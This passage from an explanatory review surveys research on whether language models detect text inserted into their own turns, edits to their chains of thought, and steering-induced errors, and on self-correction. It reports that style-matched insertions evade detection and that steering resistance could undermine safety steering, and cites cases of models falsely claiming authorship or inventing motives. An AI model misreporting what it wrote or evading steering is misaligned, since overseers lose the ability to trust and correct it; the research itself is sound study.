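Wang and colleagues inserted longer passages and included commercial models. Questions with a correct answer, or with political or ethical content, could give a model another reason to object to a passage. To avoid this, they had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates.

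The researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept a question for a model only if that model chose the same option every time. This left 346 to 673 questions for each of the eight models. They inserted the passages in one of three places: the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice.

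In the basic version of the test, the model had written the passage itself, but in response to a separate request to argue for one of the options rather than as its own answer to the question.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. Detection means the model answered, when asked afterwards, that some of the text was not its own. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Resistance means the model's final choice differed from the one the passage argued for. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the passage argued against its usual choice.

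| Where the passage went | Detected | Detected, but followed anyway | Resisted without being detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own unaltered text as changed, so these detections are not just guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, detecting 89% of altered passages in its reasoning and 66% of those at the start of its answer, with a false alarm rate of at most 4%. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the changes.

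One question was whether Opus 4.5 preferred a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. It normally chose the garden, but the researchers inserted an earlier answer in favour of the lawn. When asked for a final choice, the model switched to the garden and said its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It then said it had written all the text. It had rejected the inserted answer without detecting the insertion, and had made up a motive for it.

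Detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 across all models and conditions, partly because they depend on different features of the passage. To separate the effects of these features, the researchers had other models rephrase the passages in their own style while keeping the argument. They then estimated how much the style and the direction of the argument changed the odds of each outcome, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

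For Opus 4.5, text in another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7, while text that argued against its preference multiplied them by only 1.7. If the detection rate started at 10%, the first would raise it to about 34% and the second to 16%. The direction of the argument multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, while style had little or no effect on them. Unlike Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on the direction of the argument and not on style.

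Resistance is poor evidence that a model has noticed a mismatch, because a model with a stable preference may return to it whenever it has to choose, without checking what it wrote before. In a further test on ethics and goals such as gaining power, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the inserted passages in its reasoning, up from 49% for everyday preferences, but its ability to tell them from its own text fell almost to chance.

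### What gives an insertion away

If style is the main clue, a better imitation should be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing each model five of its own ordinary replies before asking it to write the passages. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two positions. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

This result is strong because the new passages still argued against the models' usual choices. A model that compared the text with the answer it had been about to give should have kept objecting. For some models, preferences have a statistically clear effect on detection, but they seem to add little once the style is right.

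The researchers also tried the reverse and rewrote the passages in absurd styles. Opus 4.5 detected about 90% of passages in pirate dialect, in capital letters or in "uwu" speech, a cute internet style with lines such as "h-hewwo". Gemma 3 27B, which had missed nearly everything before, detected 96% of the uwu passages but only 33% of the pirate ones and 1% of those in capitals. DeepSeek V3 did not detect any pirate passages. A modern language model can very likely tell pirate dialect from its usual prose, so DeepSeek V3 may tend to answer that it wrote everything in its turn.

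When the researchers let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts, it cited different clues depending on where the passage appeared. For passages at the start of an answer, 77% of its explanations mentioned an unfamiliar voice, and 57% mentioned claims to experiences it doesn't have, such as enjoying chewy sweets. For passages in its reasoning, 97% mentioned an odd structure, usually the visible block of thinking. The researchers had put this block in the reply because outsiders can't insert text into the model's real hidden reasoning.

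The block alone probably can't explain Opus 4.5's accuracy in detecting inserted text. The unaltered replies that Wang and colleagues print for this condition contain the same kind of block, and the model rarely disowned unaltered replies. Its explanations may therefore leave out the clue it relied on.

More realistic transcripts contain other misleading clues. The researchers had six models fix software bugs and hold ordinary conversations, then asked each model whether it had produced a given transcript. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model accepts its own transcripts and how often it rejects others, so guessing scores 50%. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on the software tasks and 52% on the conversations, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the software tasks and 74% on the conversations.

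Some models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro took credit for a bug that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed, and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 instead rejected almost every software transcript, including most of its own successful ones, so its high rejection rate for other models' work is little evidence that it can tell that work from its own. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts of AI agents taking harmful actions, but this result is similarly hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable transcripts of its own to measure false alarms.

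The testing software gave away some of the answers. When it reloaded conversations that GPT-5.2 had written, it added tags that the tested model could read but that people could not see in the usual display. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence in some of its explanations. Removing them reduced Opus 4.5's detection rate on conversations from 34% to 10%.

### Editing a chain of thought

In an informal study from November 2025, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on maths problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, even though reasoning models often go back over their earlier steps, which might make a mismatch easier to notice. They were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

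Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, ran a more systematic version. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on graduate-level science questions, a mixed set of exam questions and 30 competition maths problems. They left half of the chains of thought unaltered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. In the other half, they made one of several changes:

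- They inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest.
- They deleted the second half of the reasoning.
- They replaced all of it with another model's reasoning on the same problem.
- They paraphrased it.

In one condition, the model received the complete chain of thought and then judged whether someone had modified it. In another, it received only the first half, continued the reasoning and made the same judgment at the end. The instructions included a warning that someone might have made changes.

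Accuracy was mostly a little above chance, and the difference was often not significant. On the science and exam questions, models mostly failed to notice when half of their reasoning had been deleted, even though this is a drastic change. They were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, when they could comment while still reasoning. Accuracy was highest on the competition problems, but there were only 30 of them, so a score has to reach about 68% to differ significantly from guessing. With 200 questions, the threshold is about 57%.

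The inserted sentence about the rainforest was the easiest change to detect, presumably because it had nothing to do with the problem. When Napa and colleagues replaced it with a sentence that was relevant but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell below chance for every model.

The models also struggled to locate an edit when the researchers told them what kind it was. On the exam questions, they located an irrelevant sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but their accuracy for a deleted or paraphrased step was only a few percent. The rare successes relied on clues that any careful reader could use. In one, Kimi K2.5 pointed out that the reasoning discussed the answer options in order but skipped from G to I.

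Napa and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning that a different model had written, to find out whether models have special insight into their own reasoning. A model that checked the text against its own earlier predictions should do better on its own reasoning, because an edit there departs from what it would have written. On the exam questions, no model was significantly better on its own reasoning, and two were slightly better on other models'. The researchers conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning.

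With 200 questions in each condition, this comparison could miss a difference of up to about 10 percentage points. The instructions also differed, because the researchers told models when the reasoning came from elsewhere. Still, a large advantage would probably have shown up. The result is evidence that these four models cannot reliably check their stored intentions, at least when someone asks them to.

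Missing an edit can also change a model's answer. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that altered tokens at the end of a chain of thought can lead models to ignore the correct steps before them.

### Why the rates differ

Part of the variation comes from how researchers score detection, because detection rates and accuracies are not directly comparable. If half of the texts are altered, a model that catches 35% of the altered ones with no false alarms is right 67.5% of the time, which is better than an accuracy of 60%. Measured by accuracy, Opus 4.5's results for inserted passages are better than most of those Napa and colleagues obtained for edited reasoning, but the gap is smaller than the descriptions "substantial" and "modest" suggest.

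Asking models about changes makes a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one of the assistant's messages in each with text from another source. When they asked 14 models to rate how likely a message was to have come from a different source, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message higher than an original one about 80% of the time. When they only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering.

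In one of these conversations, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers inserted a paragraph about LangChain, a software tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100%, but when told to continue, it returned to the original topic without mentioning the paragraph. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by part of the same team (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also found that models rarely say they have detected a change during normal conversation. The original messages in this test did not come from the tested models either, so it measures whether a model can spot a change of author, not whether it recognises a departure from its own plans.

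A model may not mention a change to its text because its training doesn't reward interrupting. Assistants learn to help with the user's request, and pointing out who wrote an earlier paragraph seldom helps. Napa and colleagues found that models given no warning also didn't comment on edits to their reasoning, and their accuracy was at chance.

The wording of the question also matters. Opus 4.5 detected fewer insertions when the researchers asked whether it had written every word, without mentioning that someone might have inserted text. When they mentioned this possibility and let the model reason before answering, it detected 95% of the passages in its reasoning, and its balanced accuracy for inserted earlier answers rose from near chance to around 70%. Reasoning before answering doesn't always help, though. On the software transcripts, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 54% to 78% but lowered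 Opus 4.5's from 80% to 52%.

A warning at the start of the conversation raised Opus 4.5's detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points. This is consistent with the model weighing two explanations for an odd passage, its own mistake and someone else's interference, since a warning makes interference more likely. The warning also made the model more suspicious of unaltered text. Opus 4.5 moved away from its own unaltered earlier answers in 12% of cases with the warning, compared with 1% without it.

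Whether models notice a change depends more on how much it stands out than on its size. They detected one sentence about the rainforest more easily than the loss of half the reasoning, and 25 words in pirate dialect more easily than a full answer in the model's own style. Cetoli's single words stand out more than any of these, which may be why some models remarked on them without being asked.

Detection also varies between models. Anthropic's Claude models did best in most of the tests with inserted passages, but the other two studies didn't include them because those studies needed models that researchers can run or edit freely. Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading commercial models would also be best at detecting edits to their reasoning, but the companies don't let outsiders insert text there. The newest commercial models in any of these tests were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2,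 and their successors may do better.

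## Do models notice unintended words that their own processing produces?

Inserted text comes from outside the model, but when a person says "dog" instead of "cat", the wrong word comes from the same process that normally produces the right one. The equivalent in a language model is an error in the network's own computation that gives the wrong word a high probability.

An unintended word that the model's own processing produces should be harder to detect than one that someone inserts. When someone inserts "bread", the network has predicted a different word, so "bread" conflicts with its prediction. If the network's own processing leads it to predict "bread", the word matches the prediction, and a check against that prediction would find nothing wrong. To notice the error, the model would have to compare the word with something broader, such as the user's question or the topic it had settled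 on.

Researchers can use activation steering to make a model produce unintended words. A few such errors also occur without interference, but the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal.

### Restarting under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain simple tasks while steering them towards an irrelevant topic. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a better explanation. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends. The researchers call this recovery Endogenous Steering Resistance (ESR).

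The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features. The researchers picked features at random, but excluded the 100 most active in the model's normal answer, because these might be relevant to the question. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because models are worse at detecting their own drift towards an abstract concept, such as polite refusal, than towards a concrete one, such as Hawaiian tourism. They then added the chosen direction at one layer for every token the model wrote.

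Steering has hardly any effect when it is too weak and produces gibberish when it is too strong. To find a level in between, the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the irrelevant topic. Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92. For each feature, the researchers searched for the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30.

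Most answers either stayed on topic or derailed completely, so an average of 30 doesn't describe a typical answer. Because the answers that stayed on topic needed no correction, the rate of recovery among derailed answers is probably somewhat higher than the overall figures suggest.

Haiku counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started over, with words such as "Let me try again". Llama-3.3-70B did this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In about half of those, the last attempt scored higher than the first, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, all had ESR rates below 1%. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B well above the rest.

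Size may not explain this difference, because the models also differ in architecture and training. The researchers also steered Llama-3.3-70B earlier, about 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the smaller models. This left the large model a greater share of its layers to respond to the steering.

None of the models restarted in any of the 7,892 trials without steering. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that a model can write a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" without any internal representation of changing its mind. The unsteered trials are evidence against this sceptical view, because if the phrase were only a habit of style, it should have appeared in some of them. Something about the steered answers must have prompted it.

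The effect also doesn't depend on the autoencoder. When McKenzie and colleagues steered with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles instead, the ESR rate was 3.6%. However, the steering strength has to fall within a narrow range. In a separate test that applied the same strength to every feature, restarts were most common slightly below the average calibrated strength, and they succeeded most often at even lower strengths.

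### Changing how often the model restarts

To look for the internal basis of these restarts, the researchers shuffled Llama-3.3-70B's normal answers to their 38 questions so that each answer followed the wrong question. They then searched for features whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs, and found 26. They set these features to zero while the model wrote under steering. For comparison, they did the same with random features that were active about as often and as strongly. In a separate experiment, they left the features alone and instructed the model to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself going off topic.

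| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering (all five models) | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with the 26 selected features off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random features off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steering, with the instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Switching off the selected features reduced restarts by 25%, so they contribute to restarting, but most restarts happen without them. Only about half of the features were clearly more active when the answer didn't fit the question, and the automatically generated labels for the whole set range from hesitation in speech to document formatting. Switching off only the features that were more active on mismatched answers reduced restarts, but so did switching off only the others. A simple off-topic detector would not explain why the others had an effect.

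The researchers had used the same questions to find the features and to test them, so they repeated the test on 20 new questions. Restarts fell from about 23 in 239 responses to 14 in 238. The change was in the same direction as in the first test, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The timing of the features suggests that the model may notice its errors. In 146 recoveries, the selected features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in 50 answers that were right the first time, and they declined after the restart. Another group of features, with labels related to apologising and correcting mistakes, rose as the restart approached and peaked just after it began. But a model has to prepare any word in its activations before producing it, including "wait", so this rise could just reflect that preparation. The comparison with good answers also can't show whether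 the selected features track noticing an error or just being off topic. Off-topic answers that the model never corrected would make a better comparison.

The instruction to self-monitor had a much larger effect than the features, and it helped larger models more. It made restarts over four times as common in Llama-3.3-70B, but still only about half of them improved the answer. The instruction might just make phrases like "let me start over" more likely, so McKenzie and colleagues don't conclude that it activates an existing monitor. Researchers could check this by giving the same instruction without steering and counting the needless restarts. As with Burgess and Nozari's simulated speaker, a higher rate of repair is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms.

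Training had a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of answers that drift off topic, for instance from adding fractions to Roman aqueducts, then admit the error and start again. They trained it only on the recovery, so that it would not learn to drift. With more of these examples in training, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The researchers tested only one training method on one small model, and they suggest that training a model while steering it might work better.

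### Detecting the steering or reading the text

A model that restarts its answer might have detected a disturbance in its activations, or it might have detected from the text that the answer was off topic. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering, prefilled them into a new reply without steering, and let the model continue.

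The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases. The steered model's rate is below the earlier 7.4% because the researchers needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early. When the unsteered model restarted, it improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model.

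The unsteered model computed a fresh KV cache from the text, so it had no trace of the steering to detect, and reading the text was enough to make it react. The steering evidently made it harder for the model to react to what it had written, and then to recover.

It is still unclear what the model compares the text with. An unsteered model that reads a question about probability will prepare to write about probability, so a passage about body positions conflicts with both its plan and the question. Any reader without access to that plan would also see that the passage doesn't answer the question. The same ambiguity affects G. and Lindsey's experiment with haggis.

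Even without steering, the model continued from the off-topic passage without explicitly restarting in about nine in ten cases, though some of these answers may have returned to the question without comment. This result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models seldom mention altered text unless asked about it.

McKenzie and colleagues also examined what happens after a restart. Once a model has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences could keep it on topic, because models tend to continue in the direction of the text so far. The researchers took 447 recoveries and compared three kinds of text written under the same steering, scored for relevance on a separate scale:

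- Text written with nothing before it averaged 8.7.
- Text that followed a relevant passage, written without steering and as long as the model's own text after the restart, averaged 30.4.
- The text that the model had originally written after restarting averaged 54.5.

Relevant context therefore accounts for about 22 of the 46 points between the lowest and highest scores. McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. An admission of error may be a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text, restarting may engage internal mechanisms such as the 26 features, or the model may use the steering as information about what to avoid.

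Some of the gap would appear even if restarting had no special effect, because ESR by definition includes only restarts that improved the answer. The 447 original texts had already succeeded, while the texts in the other two conditions were new attempts, not selected for success. Having the model generate a new continuation from the words "wait, that's not right" would avoid this problem.

If the resistance is real, it could also interfere with steering that developers can use to make models safer, because the model has no way to distinguish helpful steering from an attack.

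### An intruding word

Steering can also insert a single word into otherwise normal text. Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they detected one. In one trial he injected the vector for "amphitheaters" into a late layer. The model replied that it didn't detect anything and that its mental state "feels like my typical amphitheaters". It then wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

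Lindsey counts this as a failure because his test requires the model to report the injection before it mentions the word. Otherwise, the model could have learned about the injection from its own sentence. The transcript is an anecdote, since Lindsey doesn't say how often such late reports occurred, only that they happened especially when he injected the vector in later layers. This may be because a vector added in a late layer can still make a word more likely, but few layers remain to process it in any other way. Once the word is in the text, every layer processes it as input.

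In another trial, Lindsey injected "ocean". The model denied detecting a thought, added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", and showed no sign of noticing the unintended word. That sentence is odd but could pass as a metaphor for a quiet mind, while "my typical amphitheaters" makes no sense. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference if the model notices these words by reading them.

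### The missing seahorse

No seahorse emoji exists, although many people think they remember one. In 2025, users discovered that chatbots made the same mistake. When asked to write the emoji, they produced a horse, a tropical fish or a dolphin, and sometimes a long series of failed attempts. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, who analysed the problem that year and suggested that models might have learned the mistake from people or inferred that the emoji exists because many other sea animals have one.

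Vogel used a logit lens to examine a model's processing. This method applies the network's final step to activations from earlier layers to show which tokens they make most likely. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports Vogel's finding that the late layers build a representation combining "seahorse" and "emoji". This is the right way to prepare for an emoji. An explanation reproduced in *Is there a seahorse emoji?* says that a network about to write a token has to build a vector similar to the one stored for that token in its output layer.

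The output layer compares the network's vector with the stored vector for each token and gives the closest matches the highest scores. There is no stored vector for a seahorse emoji, so the best match is another emoji that shares part of the meaning, such as a horse or a fish. The output layer cannot mark this match as an approximation, and the software picks the wrong emoji as it would any other likely token.

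The error combines a mistake with something like a slip. The model wrongly believes that the emoji exists, but it doesn't plan to write a squid or a horse. A fault in the last step makes its output differ from what its late layers represent. If the intended output is instead defined as the final probability distribution, there is no mismatch, because that distribution already favours the wrong emoji.

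Some models correct themselves after writing the wrong emoji. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji* polled six models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered that a seahorse emoji had existed since 2020, but wrote a squid emoji. It continued "Wait, let me reconsider", identified the emoji as a squid and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. GPT-4o also answered that the emoji existed, but it didn't write one and didn't correct itself. This suggests that Opus 4.5 would not have corrected itself without the wrong emoji in its text, though the comparison rests on a single answer from each model. Newer models may no longer have the problem. In Opper's *Is there a sea horse emoji?*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered that there isn't one.

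Spicker points out that models correct themselves using what they know about animals. They recognise that a dolphin is not a seahorse, but not that they have no token for a seahorse, so they try again and produce another wrong emoji. He argues that the gap between the intended and the produced emoji leaves no trace for the model to inspect. That may be too strong, because the late layers' activations contribute to the KV cache, and the last few layers could in principle attend to them when processing the next token. But the models' corrections are not evidence that they do this, because anyone who read a promise of a seahorse followed by a squid would see the error.

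The behaviour also appears in more models than Vogel's internal evidence covers. Outsiders can apply a logit lens only to models with public weights, so the same explanation is plausible but untested for Claude and GPT models.

### Answer thrashing

A more extreme case occurred while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card (2026), a report on its abilities and safety, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning repeatedly switches between two answers. In the published example, the model calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but wrote 48. It then wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", tried to correct itself and wrote 48 again. Later it blamed a demon and wrote that its own fingers were possessed. It finally derived 24 again but gave 48 as its answer.

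The correct answer was 24, but the answer key used in training wrongly listed 48, so the model had been rewarded for answering 48. To see whether the model had memorised this answer, Anthropic traced the causes of the "48" in this transcript, much as it had for "rabbit" in the couplet. The trace led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes activations in words, produced a description of the problem as a classic one whose standard answer is 48.

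The model's internal state pointed towards 48 before the model had written anything, so 48 was an intended output by the functional definition, unlike a randomly sampled token. It conflicted with another candidate, the result of the calculation. People sometimes make a similar mistake in January, when they write the old year despite knowing the new one.

The model's account of the error is partly right. "By accident" captures the conflict between its calculation and its answer, but its references to demons and fingers do not explain that conflict. When Anthropic later interviewed the model, one instance described thrashing as its computation being "overridden by something external to its reasoning". In some of the interviews, the model had first read a draft of the system card, so that instance may have been commenting on Anthropic's description. The memorised answer was also stored in the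 model's own weights, so it was not external to the model.

Anthropic found that a feature related to admitting errors, usually in speech or typing, was active in many thrashing transcripts. So was a feature for panic and anxiety, though it was also active in many long chains of thought that showed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the panic and anxiety feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. Both features could be part of how the model notices its error, or they could be responses to the many apologies and capital letters in the text.

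The system card gives no rate for thrashing. It reports that thrashing often occurred when the answer key was wrong, and that Anthropic did not see distress of this kind when people used the model in ordinary pilot tests. The trace to the "say 48" feature is a measurement, but it comes from one transcript and explains why the model wrote 48, not how it noticed that it had.

### Repairs before and after the word appears

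People repair some errors after hearing them and others much earlier. The speaker who said "v-horizontal" stopped after one sound, and the participants who avoided swear words may have corrected the error before saying anything. In all the language-model cases above, the model produced the wrong text before reacting to it. Claude reacted immediately after "amphitheaters" and after the squid, but Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote a whole passage about the wrong topic before it restarted. These repairs most resemble those of a speaker who notices an error only after hearing it.

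Models may make earlier repairs, but these would be hard to find, because if a model suppressed a wrong word before the software picked a token, the text would be fluent. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure recoveries without an explicit restart by having a judge model rate, from 0 to 10, how far each answer shifted back to the question. A person who checked 40 of the ratings gave an average of only 3.3 to the answers that the judge had scored 8 or above. Some of these answers had never gone off topic, so the researchers did not use this measure.

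Some evidence suggests that networks can correct a disturbance without writing about it. McKenzie and colleagues cite the "hydra effect", in which later layers compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Claude Opus 4.1 could also keep a representation of "aquariums" active in its middle layers and remove it before the last layer. Neither result shows that the network compared a word with an intention. The later layers might compensate automatically, and the instruction to write a particular sentence could explain why the model removed "aquariums".

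Answer thrashing might offer a better test. If 24 and 48 had similar probabilities just before the model answered, a monitor like the one Nozari describes could give a warning before either number appeared. Researchers could check whether the model hesitates more, or writes "wait" sooner, when those probabilities are close. The warning would not show which number was right, but the calculation already does.

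Noticing an error helps less when its cause is still there. Unlike the noise in Burgess and Nozari's simulation, steering doesn't average out, which probably explains why Llama's restarts succeeded less often with the steering on. The patient who was trying to say "igloo" eventually said it, but a model trying to write a seahorse emoji can't succeed because none exists. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly identified 48 as the wrong answer but couldn't stop writing it.

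## Do models find and repair their own mistakes?

Models that reason before answering often write "wait" and redo a calculation. A model can correct an error without comparing its text with an intended output, although people often cite these corrections as evidence that models monitor their own output.

Suppose a model has to add 327 and 471 and writes 788 instead of 798. It may have miscalculated, so that its activations pointed to 788 all along. That is a mistake but not a mismatch, because the text matches the output the model intended. Alternatively, the model may have arrived at 798 and then produced an 8 where the 9 should be. That is a slip, and the text departs from the intended output. The model, or anyone else, could find either error by redoing the sum, but comparing the text with the intended output would reveal only the slip.

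Self-correction is weak evidence that a model monitors its output, and failure to correct a mistake is not evidence that it doesn't. To test for monitoring, researchers also need to know what the model was about to write when the error appeared.

### Early failures

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and their answers sometimes got worse. Kamoi and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research and found no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers worked on general tasks. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

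A review can easily lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then fixes 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It gains two correct answers but loses four, so its score falls to 78. Burgess and Nozari's simulated speaker had the same problem until they raised its threshold for repairs.

These failures say little about monitoring. If the errors were mistakes, the models were reviewing them with the same beliefs that had produced them.

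### What reinforcement learning changed

Developers now train models to reason by rewarding chains of thought that end in the right answer. A model that catches its errors earns more reward, and it learns from text that contains those errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared such models with ordinary assistants. On some tasks where step-by-step computation helps, the reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as the ordinary assistants, but on LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary assistants recovered more often.

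However, most of what looks like self-correction leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. When a model continued after such a point, it reached the same answer again more than 90% of the time. Changes from a wrong answer to the right one mostly made up less than 2% of cases. Everything after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

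Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found much the same in three 32-billion-parameter models. In 84% to 89% of their chains of thought, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average.

These figures understate how often models correct themselves. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and further reasoning raises accuracy by 3 points, the model has repaired at least 15% of its wrong answers. Both studies also count corrections only after the first complete answer, so they miss any error that a model corrects partway through a calculation.

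Kang and colleagues found that the models rechecked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. The models therefore don't seem to check most where errors are most likely. Rechecking may also be useful in training data. When the researchers trained two ordinary models on chains of thought with six candidate answers instead of one, accuracy rose by about 4 points, almost entirely because the first answers improved.

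Some corrections begin before there is a visible error. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), 22% to 35% of reasoning models' self-corrections start from a suspicion, while ordinary models hardly ever correct themselves this way. Many of these suspicions are false alarms, like those of the smoke detector to which Nozari compares conflict monitoring.

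Frequent correction can also be a bad sign. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) analysed 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition problems. Isolated early repairs often occurred in correct reasoning, but the model backtracked late and repeatedly more often when its answer was wrong.

### The same error in two places

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, an ordinary benchmark can't show whether the model didn't know the right answer or knew it and still failed to correct the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. For example, the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" was followed by "The answer is 3." The model corrected this answer when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own turn.

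Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training. The table gives the share of replies that reached the right answer, averaged across the models.

| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Errors added to school maths solutions | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Errors that language models had made in maths solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

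Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For the school maths solutions, this is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%. The average over all models and datasets was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3%, to about 7%. But every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

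We can learn more about monitoring from this design than from an ordinary benchmark, because the models have shown that they can fix the errors. The inserted text also often differs from what the model intended to write, since a model that can add 1 and 1 was almost certainly not about to write 3. A model that compared its text with its plan would have an extra reason to object to an error in its own turn, but the models objected less to those errors.

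The models may have detected the errors without repairing them. Wang and colleagues found that models rarely mention altered text unless asked. A wrong answer from a user also calls for a response, whereas a model can simply stop after a finished answer in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have written the text from the effect of where it comes in the conversation.

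Steering experiments show that the network's internal representation of this difference in roles affects its accuracy. Tsui averaged the activations at the end of the error in each condition and took the difference. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this difference, towards the user condition, raised its accuracy on errors in its own turn from 2% to 26% on the school maths problems. Shifting them in a random direction had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations towards the user condition, so it must work mostly through another mechanism. Tsui suspects that models learn from ordinary text that such words precede a second look.

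Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contained dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of them were about maths. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On average, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 90% when "Wait" was added, close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

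Results differ for errors that models make themselves. Tsui took errors that small models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and dataset. We would expect this if most natural errors are mistakes, because a model that calculates the sum as 788 is unlikely to reject 788 in anyone's message. But the sample excludes errors that the models had already caught, and those might include more slips.

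Other experiments with inserted errors have had mixed results on how well models recover. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models could usually recognise a passage about a different question as irrelevant, but tended to continue it when it appeared in their own reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open models often corrected inserted errors, even without training on long chains of thought. The kind of insertion may matter, because a single wrong step leaves the model the rest of the reasoning to work from, while a long passage on another question gives it a new topic to follow.

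### Signals of error in the activations

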